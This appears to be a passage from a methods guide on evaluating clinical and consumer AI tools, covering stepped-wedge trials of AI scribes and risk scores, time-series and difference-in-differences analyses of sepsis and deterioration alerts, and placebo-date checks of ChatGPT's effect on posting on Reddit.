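A stepped wedge can also randomise individuals rather than groups. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes a 24-week trial at UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system. Sixty-six outpatient clinicians received an AI scribe from the company Abridge in three waves, six weeks apart. The trial randomly assigned clinicians to waves within each specialty.

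The two main outcomes, burnout and professional fulfilment, came from a questionnaire that UW Health already used routinely, so the researchers could use earlier answers to calculate how many clinicians they needed. The scribe reduced burnout by 0.44 points on a scale from 1 to 5 (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.62), from an average of about 2.5. It raised fulfilment by 0.14 points (0.004 to 0.28). The increase in fulfilment was not statistically significant, even though its interval just excludes zero, because the researchers had split the usual 5% threshold between the two main outcomes. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* reports a P value of 0.04 for fulfilment, which needed to be below 0.025.

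Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that clinicians also spent about 22 fewer minutes a day on notes (0.36 hours). This result is solid, since it barely changed when the researchers dropped the most extreme 0.5% of values. After-hours work fell by half an hour a day, but without the highest 3% of values the reduction was only 11 minutes and no longer statistically significant.

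The burnout result calls for more caution than the result for time on notes because clinicians rated their own burnout. Everyone in the trial had volunteered to use the scribe and knew whether they had it yet. Clinicians in the third wave may have reported more burnout partly because they were still waiting, which would exaggerate the benefit. They also began with more burnout than the other two waves (2.74, compared with 2.36 and 2.33), by chance. If some of them were having an unusually bad month when the trial began, they would have recovered somewhat while still waiting, making the benefit look smaller.

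These estimates measure the effect of offering clinicians the scribe, whether or not they used it (the intention-to-treat effect). The typical clinician with access used it for 71% of notes.

UW Health had also tried the scribe with fewer clinicians before the trial. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* (2025) reports that the accuracy of diagnosis codes fell from 79% to 35% after a change to the note template, then recovered once staff redesigned the template and retrained users. If this had happened during the trial, the first wave would have had a much worse tool than the third. Organisations should find such faults before the first group switches, because every later step depends on the groups receiving roughly the same tool.

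### Two risk scores in Maryland

The University of Maryland Medical System is using a stepped wedge to test two AI scores at once. SEPSys predicts whether a patient will develop sepsis in the next four hours, and RESCUE predicts whether a patient will deteriorate, for example through a cardiac arrest or an unplanned move to intensive care. The trial has a factorial design, with some hospital units using one score, some the other, some both and some neither. This lets the researchers learn about both scores from the same patients and find out whether the second adds anything to the first.

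The trial started in February 2026 and aims to include 150,000 patients. A copy of its registration on the website Syfrah, updated in May 2026, shows two of the eight hospitals recruiting. The researchers expect to finish collecting data on the main outcome in December 2027 and on everything else a year later.

That main outcome is how soon staff measure a patient's vital signs after a score rises, so it tracks the care process rather than the patient's health. Deterioration and the time to sepsis treatment matter more, but they are among the secondary outcomes.

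Results from a Brazilian trial should come sooner. *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings*, by da Silva, de Andrade and colleagues, describes a stepped wedge in nine cities, where general practitioners move month by month from reading chest X-rays alone to reading them with AI. The researchers expect to publish by January 2027, but their main outcome is how accurately the doctors read the X-rays, not what happens to patients.

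### When the effect changes with use

People need time to learn a new tool, and some lose interest in it after a few weeks. Kenny, Voldal and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials*, worked out what the standard model measures in such cases. For the four-group schedule above, if the correlation between a group's averages in different periods is 0.5, their formula gives:

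estimate = 0.9E₁ + 0.3E₂ − 0.05E₃ − 0.15E₄

E₁ is the effect in a group's first period with the system, E₂ the effect in its second, and so on. The weights add up to 1, so the estimate is correct if the effect never changes. If it does change, the estimate can be badly wrong. In these invented cases, the numbers are minutes saved per task:

| How the effect changes | E₁ | E₂ | E₃ | E₄ | True average | Model's estimate |
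|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Grows steadily | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| Starts late | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 | −0.8 |
| Fades | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 4.25 |

In the third case the system never slows anyone down, yet the model estimates that it adds almost a minute per task. This happens because the model compares groups that are just starting with groups that already have the system. If group A is still getting faster in period 4, the model counts part of A's progress as a trend that affects everyone and subtracts it from the estimated effect on group C.

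Hussey and Hughes recommend making each period long enough for the system to reach its full effect. Researchers can also leave out the weeks just after each switch. If the effect may keep changing, Kenny and colleagues suggest estimating a separate effect for each length of use and averaging them. This gives the right answer in all four cases, but it commonly requires 1.5 to 3 times as many participants, according to later work cited in *Adequacy radii for stepped-wedge trials with time-varying effects* (Halkiewicz and Alexeev, 2026).

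It takes so many partly because every group has the system in the last period. Only group A reaches four periods with the system, and it does so when there is no group without the system to compare it with. Halkiewicz and Alexeev propose keeping a few groups waiting until the measurements end. In a design with 24 groups and five periods, the separate-effects analysis has 2.27 times the variance of the standard one. Leaving four groups waiting reduces this to 1.52 times.

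Researchers often test whether the effect changed and go back to the standard model if they find no sign of it. But the test can easily miss a change large enough to make the standard model's results unreliable. Halkiewicz and Alexeev examined a trial of digital support for tuberculosis patients in 18 health facilities. Even if the effect had varied so much that the standard 95% interval contained the true average less than half the time, the test would have detected the variation only 37% of the time.

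Afshar and Baumann found no sign that the scribe's effect varied over time, but with three waves and 66 people, they could easily have missed such variation. They expected a correlation of 0.65 between one clinician's scores at different times. In a standard three-wave trial with that correlation, Kenny and colleagues' formula gives weights of 1.12, 0.13 and −0.25 to the effects in the first, second and third periods of use. The estimated fall in burnout therefore mostly describes the first six weeks with a scribe, when novelty may help, and isn't good evidence of how clinicians feel after a year.

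AI systems add another complication because suppliers update them. An update in period 4 changes the effect on groups A, B and C at the same time, although they have had the system for different lengths of time. Lee, Turner and Kenny (2024), in *Analysis of Stepped-Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials when treatment effects vary*, advise researchers to decide while planning whether they expect effects to vary with length of use or with the calendar, since the wrong choice can produce severely misleading estimates. The effects of AI are likely to vary with both. UW Health could not control updates to its scribe and was not guaranteed notice of them, so its researchers checked every two weeks for sudden changes in use and working time.

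### Groups that do not wait

A long wait for the rollout gives people time to find the system, or something like it, on their own. In SCREEN, nurses acknowledged alerts for about 12% of the flagged patients in the control group, even though those alerts were supposed to be hidden. Most of these patients had probably moved to a ward with the visible alert, or were still in hospital when their own ward switched. The researchers had foreseen this and planned a second analysis that excluded patients admitted to a ward in the 90 days before its switch.

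This contamination would be worse for an AI assistant, because staff waiting for the official tool can open a similar one on their phones. Waiting can also make the tool's effect look larger than it is, if a manager puts off other improvements because the AI is coming. Results in the control periods are then worse than they would have been without a planned launch, and the measured effect includes the recovery from that slump.

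Shorter waits reduce both problems. Telling groups their start date late also helps, and SCREEN gave each ward only a month's notice. Researchers should still analyse every group by its planned start date, because groups that start early are likely to be the keenest.

When researchers publish their statistical model before the results, as the SCREEN researchers did, it prevents them from later choosing whichever model gives the best result, but the model may still be wrong. They can rely less on the model by reporting the outcomes for each period separately and comparing groups only within the same period. They can also shuffle the order of the groups thousands of times to see how often chance alone would produce an effect as large as the one they found.

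### Who should wait, and for how long

The ethical argument for the stepped wedge, that no group goes without the system for good, is weaker than its supporters often suggest. If nobody knows whether a system helps, a trial that gives it to only half of the groups treats the other half no worse, and it exposes fewer people to possible harm than a stepped wedge, which gives everyone the system before anyone knows the result. If there is already good evidence that the system helps, making people wait needs some other justification.

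When a real shortage means that some districts have to wait, choosing the order by lottery is fairer than letting the richest or best-connected district go first. Hussey and Hughes describe a plan in Washington state to give patients with chlamydia or gonorrhoea medicine to pass on to their sexual partners. An earlier trial had shown that this reduced repeat infections, and health officials had agreed to introduce it across the state. Twenty-four county health districts were to start six at a time, at six-month intervals.

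Software is seldom scarce in this way, since a hospital can switch on an alert for every ward in one afternoon. Trainers and money for licences may be scarce, but the wait should last only as long as the shortage. SCREEN's last five wards received the alert about 18 months after the first five. Training a ward took a month at most, so the two-month steps were probably longer than necessary for training. The extra delay was fair only because nobody knew whether the alert helped.

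The delay may still have led to avoidable deaths. If the alert really prevented one death per 206 patients, using it for the 30,613 patients in the control group would have prevented about 150 more deaths. The researchers planned no interim analysis, so they could not have used early results to shorten anyone's wait.

Checking the results repeatedly during a trial makes a false positive more likely. If researchers test five times at the usual 5% level and stop at the first significant result, they will wrongly declare an effect in about 14% of trials of systems that have none. They therefore need a much stricter threshold for early results, such as a P value below 0.001. SCREEN would probably not have met that threshold at its halfway point, because with half the data and the same effect, its P value would have been about 0.02.

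The delay should end early if the benefit, measured by an outcome that matters to the people affected, passes a threshold the researchers set in advance and the remaining groups are ready to use the system safely. An independent committee should make that decision and be able to postpone the next step if harms appear. It needs to review the results more often when more is at stake. Patients may die waiting for an effective sepsis alert, whereas clinicians who wait three months for a scribe lose some free evenings.

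The same test applies to groups that stay on a waiting list after the last step. Making them wait is fair as long as the benefit is uncertain, they know when the wait will end, and they receive the system promptly afterwards. It stops being fair once the evidence is strong enough to end the delay for everyone else.

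## What can the record from before a launch show when everyone gets the tool at once?

When a hospital introduces a tool everywhere on the same day, no wards are left without it for comparison, so the main evidence is the hospital's own records from before the launch. Son Llàtzer, a 450-bed hospital in Palma, Spain, launched BIAlert-Sepsis hospital-wide in March 2019. The system uses machine learning to predict which patients will develop sepsis in the next 24 hours. It replaced a set of fixed alert rules that the hospital had used since 2011.

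*Prospective economic evaluation of a predictive artificial intelligence model for sepsis* (Giglio, Macias-Fassio and colleagues, 2026) compared 6,168 patients with sepsis from before the launch with 1,871 from after it. The mean cost of an admission fell by 7.1%, from 26,517 to 24,630 euros. Instead of using the hospital's actual bills, the researchers multiplied each patient's days in intensive care and on ordinary wards by fixed 2025 prices, so inflation can't distort the comparison. A lower cost therefore means a shorter stay or less of it in intensive care.

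### Fitting one line before the launch and another after

The standard model for an interrupted time series, segmented regression, fits a straight line to the records from before the launch and lets the line jump and change slope afterwards:

outcome = b₀ + b₁·time + b₂·after + b₃·time since launch + error

"Time" is the number of quarters (or months) since the records began. "After" is 0 before the launch and 1 from then on. "Time since launch" is 0 until the launch and then counts upwards. The last column gives the estimates for the cost of an admission at Son Llàtzer, with 95% confidence intervals. The figure for b₀ is a rough calculation from the average cost and the slope.

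| Term | Meaning | Son Llàtzer, in euros |
|---|---|---|
| b₀ | The level when the records begin | About 28,600 |
| b₁ | The change per quarter before the launch | −129 (−204 to −54) |
| b₂ | The sudden change at the launch | −1,550 (−3,125 to +24) |
| b₃ | The change in the slope after the launch | +116 per quarter (−150 to +382) |

The estimated effect k quarters after the launch is the gap between the new line and the old one extended past the launch, or b₂ + b₃k. A year after the launch, the estimated saving at Son Llàtzer would be 1,550 − 4 × 116, or about 1,090 euros, and it would disappear after 13 quarters.

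Both the sudden drop and the change in slope are uncertain. The P value for the drop was 0.05, and its confidence interval just includes zero. The interval for the slope is so wide that the earlier decline could have become more than twice as steep or turned into a rise. Covid-19 disrupted the hospital from March 2020, only 11 months after the comparison period began, which left fewer than four full quarters of undisrupted data, too few to estimate a slope precisely.

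### Seasons, bad patches and the length of a baseline

A straight line can't fit a winter peak, so analysts usually add a term for each month or quarter of the year. This takes at least two years of records, because a single year isn't enough to distinguish a seasonal rise from a trend. After adjustment, admissions at Son Llàtzer cost 13.3% more in August than in January, nearly twice the fall under study. But August was the only one of 11 months to differ significantly from January, and chance alone would produce at least one such month about 40% of the time. Season probably explains little of the fall, since the records from after the launch include every calendar month at least twice.

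Successive measurements also tend to resemble each other, because a flu outbreak or a shortage of nurses can last for months. Ordinary regression treats the months as independent, which usually makes the confidence intervals too narrow. If the correlation between neighbouring months is 0.5, the average of 24 months is only about as reliable as the average of eight independent ones.

Giglio and colleagues checked for this with the Durbin–Watson statistic, which is 2 when neighbouring measurements are unrelated and falls towards 0 as they become more alike. They got 1.6, which implies a correlation of about 0.2, and they used standard errors that allow for it.

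The number of measurements needed depends on how far ahead the evaluator wants to project. Suppose the monthly average wait in an emergency department varies around its trend with a standard deviation of 10 minutes, independently from month to month. The table shows the standard error of the wait projected for a year after the launch, assuming the trend continues.

| Months recorded before launch | Standard error of the projection |
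|---|---|
| 6 | 35 minutes |
| 12 | 15 minutes |
| 24 | 7 minutes |
| 36 | 5 minutes |
| 48 | 4 minutes |

Two years of monthly records is a sensible minimum, and more are needed if neighbouring months are strongly correlated. Going back much further adds less and less information, and the oldest records may date from when the hospital worked quite differently.

### A fall that had already begun

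Son Llàtzer had 33 quarters of records from before the launch, from January 2011 to March 2019, which is plenty for estimating a trend. Over that period, the cost of an admission fell by about 129 euros a quarter. The period with BIAlert-Sepsis runs from April 2019 to June 2024, and its midpoint is 27 quarters after the midpoint of the earlier period. If the old trend had continued, the average cost of an admission would have been about 3,500 euros lower in the second period than in the first, even without the tool.

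Costs actually fell by 1,887 euros per patient. That left them about 1,600 euros higher than the old trend implied, although the raw comparison makes the launch look like a success. Across the confidence interval for the trend's slope, the predicted fall ranges from about 1,460 to 5,510 euros, so the tool's estimated effect ranges from a saving of about 430 euros per patient to an increase of about 3,600 euros relative to the trend.

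Projecting a line for almost seven years is risky because declines tend to slow down, as the error rate in the hypothetical clinic would have done. But the conclusion hardly depends on the projection, because the trend had already brought the cost down to about 24,400 euros by the launch, slightly below the average of 24,630 for the years that followed.

Covid makes those later years hard to interpret. Giglio and colleagues left out patients from March 2020 to October 2022 when they compared the averages. The midpoint used above falls inside that gap. Counting only the months they kept moves the midpoint to about April 2022 and raises the predicted fall to about 3,700 euros. Leaving out the worst of the pandemic was reasonable, but 20 of the 31 remaining months come from just afterwards, when the hospital was returning to normal.

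Their segmented regression has separate terms for covid. Costs jumped by 5,128 euros when it arrived, and from November 2022 they fell by 2,050 euros a quarter more than before. Giglio and colleagues suggest that this decline may be partly due to the alerts becoming fully integrated, but accept that they cannot separate this effect from the hospital's recovery. Recovery is a much more likely cause. The extra decline adds up to more than half the average cost of an admission over 20 months, and it began when the alerts had already been running for three and a half years. The researchers themselves assume that use of the alerts rose only from 80% to 100% in the fourth year.

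### A 26% saving and a 528% return

Giglio and colleagues also report an adjusted saving of 26.1%, compared with a raw saving of 7.1%. Their model adjusts for patients' characteristics, but patients before and after the launch were similar in age, sex and organ damage, so those three characteristics can't explain the gap between the two figures.

The model's yearly cost trend can explain the estimated saving of 26.1%. In the model, costs rise by 4.7% a year, which compounds to nearly 40% over the seven years between the average patient before the launch and the average patient after it. A saving of 26% would roughly cancel that supposed rise. Yet in the segmented regression, costs at the same hospital were falling by about 2% a year before the launch. Inflation cannot explain the contradiction because the prices are fixed. The rise may come from the high costs just after covid, since the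 model fits one yearly trend to both periods. Either way, 26.1% is not a credible estimate of what the tool saved.

The claimed return on investment is 528% over five years. The system cost 200,000 euros to install and costs 100,000 euros a year to maintain. The researchers credited it with saving about 1,800 euros per patient, nearly all of the unadjusted fall in cost per patient, and reduced that figure to allow for imperfect accuracy and gradual adoption.

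On the same assumptions, the tool would pay for itself if it saved only about 290 euros per patient, and its return would be −100% if it saved nothing. But the trend from before the launch predicted a larger fall than the one that occurred, so the comparison gives no good reason to think the tool saved even 290 euros.

Fewer than 3% of the researchers' 10,000 simulations showed a loss. The researchers varied inputs such as prices and the number of patients, but used the raw fall as their starting estimate of the tool's effect. The reported interval for the five-year gain, from 3.51 to 3.55 million euros, is narrow mainly because they ran so many simulations, and running more would narrow it further.

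Giglio and colleagues also warn that 1,800 euros is an upper limit because a bed that one patient leaves early still costs money, and another patient soon fills it. They did not measure deaths or the time to antibiotics in this study. The share of patients who went to intensive care fell from 34.4% to 30.4%, which could mean that earlier treatment kept them from getting worse or that some patients who needed intensive care didn't get it. The researchers favour the first explanation because a separate analysis of the hospital found no rise in deaths.

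### Borrowing a trend from another hospital

A second hospital without the tool would have helped separate the tool's effect from the effects of covid and gradual improvement. If that hospital's costs had fallen by 500 euros between the same two periods, the difference-in-differences estimate would have been a saving of 1,387 euros. If its costs had fallen by 3,000 euros, the estimate would have been an extra cost of 1,113 euros.

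Either answer assumes that costs at the two hospitals would have changed by the same amount without the tool, which is known as the parallel trends assumption. Records showing that costs moved in parallel for eight years before the launch would make this more plausible, but covid might still have hit one hospital much harder.

The comparison also depends on whether evaluators measure changes in euros or percentages. If one hospital's costs fall from 20,000 to 18,000 euros and another's from 10,000 to 9,000, both have fallen by 10%, but the first has fallen by 1,000 euros more. Evaluators should choose between the two measures before the launch, based on which one kept the hospitals' costs moving in parallel in the past.

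With a long baseline, using the whole series is better than comparing two averages. The analyst can subtract the second hospital's cost from the first's in every quarter and fit the segmented regression to the difference. Seasonal effects and shocks that affect both hospitals equally then cancel out, and a steady difference in trend does not bias the estimate.

Giglio and colleagues say that they had no suitable comparison hospital with similar cost data and an established sepsis programme. The lack of cost data should not have ruled out a comparison, since they calculated costs by multiplying days in bed by fixed prices, and any hospital can count days. Finding a hospital that identified sepsis in the same way would have been harder. They could also have used patients at Son Llàtzer who had no infection, such as those with heart attacks, as a comparison group. A sepsis alert should barely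 affect these patients, but covid and changes in how quickly the hospital discharges people would affect both groups.

Often no single hospital follows the same course as the one with the tool. Synthetic control finds the mixture of hospitals without the tool that most closely tracks the hospital with it before the launch. After the launch, the same mixture stands in for the counterfactual. In this invented example, the figures are costs per admission in thousands of euros, and the launch comes at the end of year 3.

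| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital B | 26.0 | 25.0 | 24.0 | 23.0 |
| Hospital C | 21.0 | 20.0 | 22.0 | 20.0 |
| 60% of B plus 40% of C | 24.0 | 23.0 | 23.2 | 21.8 |
| Hospital with the tool | 24.0 | 23.0 | 23.2 | 21.0 |

Neither B nor C alone would work as a comparison, but the mixture matches perfectly for three years. The estimated saving in year 4 is 800 euros. Three years are too few, because a computer choosing from 20 hospitals could match almost any three numbers by luck. A close match over 30 quarters would be much more convincing.

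To judge whether 800 euros is more than chance, the analyst repeats the procedure for each hospital without the tool, as though that hospital had launched it. If the hospital that did launch the tool has the largest gap of the 11, the P value is 1/11, or 0.09. With only ten other hospitals, even a very large effect could not reach the usual threshold of 0.05. The method also fails for a hospital at the extreme, such as one whose patients are sicker than those at every other hospital, because no mixture of the others can match it.

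### Sites that start at different times

Many launches that look simultaneous from outside happen site by site, in an order that managers choose. Sites that start later can then serve as a comparison for those that start earlier, though the order isn't random, unlike in a stepped wedge. The usual analysis is a two-way fixed effects regression, which gives a single estimate of the tool's effect. That estimate can be badly wrong if the effect changes with use, and the standard stepped-wedge model, which is closely related, has the same weakness.

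Suppose two hospitals adopt an AI scribe that saves two minutes per note in the first period of use and four in the second, and nothing else changes.

| Minutes saved per note | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Hospital B | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The regression in effect averages two comparisons. Between periods 1 and 2, hospital A gains two minutes more than B, which is correct for a first period of use. Between periods 2 and 3, hospital B starts using the scribe and gains two minutes, but A also gains two because its doctors are getting better at using it, so the difference is zero. The regression therefore estimates a saving of one minute, while the actual average over the three periods of use is 2.7 minutes.

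Callaway and Sant'Anna, two economists, devised an estimator that leaves out the second comparison. It measures each site's change since just before its own launch, subtracts the change at sites that still lack the tool, and averages the results. In this example, it correctly estimates an effect of two minutes for hospital A's first period. It can't produce an estimate for period 3, because by then both hospitals have the scribe.

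In real life nobody knows the true effect, so it is hard to tell how much the choice of method matters. *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (Alenezi, 2026) avoids this problem by simulating 5,000 software teams for a year. Some adopted AI tools in week 16, 24 or 32, and about 30% never did. The simulation also ran each adopting team without AI, using the same random draws, so the difference between the two runs was exactly the effect of the AI. The table compares that effect with the estimates from three methods, for the share of software releases that fail and the number of releases.

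| | Rise in the share of releases that fail | Rise in the number of releases |
|---|---|---|
| True effect | 4.14 points | 21% |
| Before and after, adopters only | 4.53 points | 22% |
| Two-way fixed effects | 3.82 points | 18% |
| Callaway and Sant'Anna | 4.33 points | 21% |

The before-and-after comparison gave too high an estimate for failures because defects were becoming more common in all the simulated teams, with or without AI. The two-way regression's estimates were too low on both measures, and their confidence intervals did not include the true values. The newer estimator's estimate for failures was also about 5% too high, but its interval (4.07 to 4.63) included the true value.

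These errors are all small because the simulated effects nearly reached full size within about 12 weeks and many teams never adopted AI, which limited the weight of the bad comparisons. A tool that takes a year to learn could produce much larger errors. The size of the error in a before-and-after comparison depends entirely on the underlying trend, which was mild in the simulation but larger than the entire raw fall in Palma.

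For a small organisation, chance is a bigger problem than the choice of estimator. Alenezi found that the newer method needed 48 teams to have an 89% chance of detecting the rise in failures, and 384 teams to show reliably whether well-run teams suffered less. Real records contain mistakes about who used AI and when, so they would require more teams. Yet one study of real teams covers just 42 software changes by a single team, whose failure rate fell from 14.3% to 8.7%. If those changes were split about evenly between the two periods, that is roughly one fewer failure.

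### Alerts in 11 New Jersey hospitals

The Epic Deterioration Index is a score from 0 to 100 that predicts which hospital patients are about to get much worse. Hundreds of hospitals use it. In July 2026, NEJM AI published a study of its use at 11 New Jersey hospitals run by RWJBarnabas Health. The study covered 23,132 high-risk patients. RWJBarnabas Health (2026) reports that the death rate among these patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the hospitals introduced automatic alerts. After adjustment for the patients' risk, the odds of dying in hospital were 18% lower.

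The raw percentages correspond to a 24% fall in the odds, so the adjustment removed about a quarter of the apparent benefit. Judging by their records, patients after the launch must have been at somewhat lower risk to begin with. They may also have been healthier in ways that weren't recorded.

The alerts changed what staff did. The alerts went directly to rapid response teams, critical care staff who come to the bedside of a patient in trouble, and the share of high-risk stays in which a team was called rose from 25.3% to 37.5%. If the adjusted result is entirely due to the alerts, they prevented about 3.3 deaths per 100 high-risk patients with 12 extra calls, or about one death for every four extra calls. That rate is surprisingly high, especially since transfers to intensive care did not increase significantly. Some patients who would have had a call anyway probably got it sooner, which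 would explain part of the benefit.

Other changes at the same hospitals could account for more of the result. In *Using AI to find patients who are getting sicker quicker* (Southwick, 2026), Andy Anderson, who co-wrote the study, explains that the hospitals also standardised their response teams and made sure that a full team was available day and night. That change might save lives even without the score. RWJBarnabas Health itself attributes the benefit to the combination of staff education, greater awareness and the alerts. The result is therefore best read as the effect of the whole programme, and a hospital that introduced only the score should expect a smaller benefit.

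Deaths were also falling more widely. *RWJBarnabas Initiatives Reduce Hospital Mortality Rate by 20%* (Cheney, 2024) describes several initiatives over the two years to June 2024. They began when managers looked at death rates after the pandemic and saw room for improvement. They included a separate sepsis alert and, according to AONL's *RWJBarnabus reduces patient mortality by 20%*, a new process for reviewing deaths. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool*, the flagship hospital began piloting the tool in May 2023, three more hospitals followed later that year, and the rest started in March 2024.

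Most of the hospitals therefore had the deterioration alerts for only about three of the 24 months in which deaths fell by 20%. The death rate among high-risk patients in the study also fell by about a fifth, from 23.1% to 18.6%. Adjusting for how ill each patient was does not remove the effect of an improvement in care that was already under way, or of covid fading.

The mix of patients counted as high-risk may also have changed. The hospitals alerted the response team when a patient's score reached 60. If nurses measured blood pressure and breathing more often once the alerts were live, more patients with a brief bad reading would reach that score, and the group's death rate would fall even if the alerts saved no one. The health system was also still installing Epic's record software until October 2024, so some hospitals may have had few earlier scores for comparison. Becker's Hospital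 Review reports that deaths among all inpatients were 15% lower six months after the full launch, which a change in who gets flagged can't explain. However, that figure came from the health system's own early data and could reflect a decline that began before the launch.

Because the hospitals started on different dates, analysts can do better than a simple before-and-after comparison. From May 2023 to February 2024, the flagship had alerts while at least seven of the other hospitals did not. Analysts could compare patients who triggered an alert at the flagship with patients elsewhere whose scores would have triggered one, then subtract any difference that already existed between the two groups before May 2023. The three hospitals that joined later in 2023 would add evidence, using an estimator that never treats them as comparison hospitals after their alerts begin.

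Parallel trends would be a strong assumption here, because the flagship is an academic centre and many of the others are community hospitals. Each hospital's monthly death rates, going back at least two years, would show whether the rates had been moving together. It matters just as much when each hospital started the sepsis alert and the new response teams. If they started at the same time as the deterioration alerts, no statistical method can separate their effects.

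A study of the same index at another hospital avoided the problem of trends by comparing patients with scores just above the alert threshold with patients just below it. According to *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, the alerts and the teamwork that went with them reduced escalations of care, such as emergency calls and moves to intensive care, by 10.4 percentage points, with an interval of 0.8 to 20.1 points. The benefit could therefore be large or almost nothing. The estimate also applies only to patients near the threshold, not to those with the highest scores, who are the most likely to die.

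## What did the public launch of ChatGPT change, and why do studies disagree?

OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022 without setting up a comparison group, and nobody had collected a baseline to measure its effects against. Researchers have therefore studied the launch through data kept for other reasons, including old posts on Reddit and Stack Overflow, Wikipedia's page views and companies' payroll records.

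Websites where people answer strangers' questions are a natural place to look for an effect, because a chatbot can answer many of those questions immediately. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, Xue and colleagues, Gao and Hahn, Burtch and colleagues, and Koonchanok have each estimated how posting changed. The table gives their results as Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) report them in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*.

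| Estimate | What it covers | Comparison group | Change after the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues | Stack Overflow, where programmers ask and answer questions | Other websites | 25% fall |
| Xue and colleagues | Stack Overflow | Within Stack Overflow | 14% fall |
| Gao and Hahn | 17 advice communities on Reddit | The same communities a year earlier | 8.3% fall |
| Burtch and colleagues | Software developers' communities on Reddit | The same communities a year earlier | No fall |
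| Koonchanok | One Reddit community for people preparing for a test | None, only a projection from its own past | No fall, and a rise in one kind of request |

Comparing Stack Overflow with other websites helps to account for trends across the web, but the estimate still includes the effect of anything else that changed only on Stack Overflow, such as its rules. Comparing a community with its own figures from a year earlier can't separate ChatGPT's effect from a decline that was already under way. Estimates also depend on the choice of analysis. Xue and colleagues reported a fall of 2.6% in a conference version of their study and 14% in the published one.

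### Advice and hobbies on Reddit

Ibrahim and Zaki counted monthly posts in 26 Reddit communities that give factual advice, such as r/legaladvice and r/techsupport. They compared these with 90 hobby communities that cover the same range of sizes, such as r/knitting and r/houseplants, where people mostly post photos and projects that a chatbot can't replace. Anything that affected all of Reddit should have affected both groups. They assigned every community to its group before looking at any results.

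The study compared December 2021 to May 2022 with the same six months a year later, which controls for seasonal swings such as a rush of tax questions in spring. Using difference-in-differences, it estimated that posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby communities, with a 95% confidence interval from a 3.4% fall to a 14.5% rise. The number of advice posts could still have fallen. If posts in the hobby communities fell by 10%, for example, a 5.1% relative rise would mean that posts in the advice communities fell by about 5%.

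The hobby communities are a good but imperfect comparison group. In one of them, r/suggestmeabook, people ask for book recommendations, which ChatGPT also gives. If ChatGPT caused a fall there too, the comparison would understate any fall in the advice communities.

### 66 launches that never happened

A placebo date is a pretend launch date before the real one. Researchers use it to see what effect their method measures when the launch can't have caused one. Ibrahim and Zaki repeated their whole analysis at 66 placebo dates, the earliest in January 2017. They also applied it to two more kinds of community: 29 where people look for emotional support, such as r/GriefSupport, and six where people ask questions out of curiosity, such as r/explainlikeimfive. All the figures below are changes relative to the hobby communities, converted from the researchers' logarithms.

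| Communities | After the real launch | Average at placebo dates | Range at placebo dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual advice | +5.1% | −0.4% | −12.5% to +9.7% |
| Emotional support | −1.8% | +11.0% | −17.1% to +27.4% |
| Curiosity | −18.3% | −17.9% | −24.8% to −10.2% |

The curiosity communities show why this check matters. Their posts fell by 18.3% after the launch (P = 0.002), but the same method also showed a fall at all 66 placebo dates. These communities had been losing nearly a fifth of their posts each year for at least five years, perhaps because search engines were getting better at answering the kind of question people ask there. ChatGPT is also good at such questions, so without the check the fall could easily have been attributed to it.

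The old trend doesn't prove that ChatGPT had no effect on these communities. The decline might have slowed without ChatGPT, and the method could have detected only a change of about 9% or more.

The false effects were as large as the published ones. Even the advice communities, whose average was close to zero, appeared to lose as much as 12.5% of their posts at one placebo date. Ibrahim and Zaki argue that this kind of drift is enough to explain why earlier studies disagree. This is plausible for the Reddit studies, but nobody has shown it directly, because Ibrahim and Zaki ran their own method at the placebo dates, not the earlier studies' methods. It is less convincing for Stack Overflow, which they did not study, and they accept that people may really have left that site while continuing to ask for advice on Reddit.

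Ibrahim and Zaki also conclude that every group's result matched its earlier trend, but this isn't true of the emotional-support communities. These had grown by an average of 11% a year relative to the hobby communities, then fell 1.8% relative to them after the launch. The reasoning used to conclude that ChatGPT didn't cause the curiosity communities' decline would imply that it caused a shortfall of about 12% here. More likely, the growth had already stopped, since posts in the emotional-support communities levelled off in late 2021. An average over five years of placebo dates can be a poor guide to the trend just before a launch.

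### How large a fall could the study have missed?

Ibrahim and Zaki calculated that their design could reliably detect a fall of about 14%, yet they report that their results rule out any fall larger than 3.4%. Both figures can be right because the confidence interval is centred on an estimated increase of 5.1%. If the estimate had been zero, an interval of the same width would have included falls of up to about 8%, and the study could barely have excluded Gao and Hahn's 8.3% fall.

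The result therefore depends on an increase that may be partly luck. The increase was 8.8% in the 60% of communities that the researchers had set aside while they developed their method, but there was a fall of 0.3% in the other 40%.

The placebo dates suggest that the interval is also a little too narrow. The standard error of the main estimate is about 4%, but the results for advice communities at the 66 dates had a standard deviation of about 6%. Using 6%, the study would rule out only falls larger than about 7%. Ibrahim and Zaki advise against using the spread this way because neighbouring dates share most of their data. Across five dates a year apart, the standard deviation was about 5%, which would rule out falls larger than about 5%. A fall of 4% is therefore quite possible, though a fall of 8.3% still looks unlikely.

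These findings cover one website in the first six months after the launch, when far fewer people used chatbots than do now. Ibrahim and Zaki also compared 2021–22 with 2024–25 and found that posts in the advice communities rose by 24% relative to the hobby communities. They sensibly do not attribute this rise to ChatGPT. In 2024 Google signed a licensing deal with Reddit and began to show AI summaries above its search results, and either change could have affected how many people reached Reddit.

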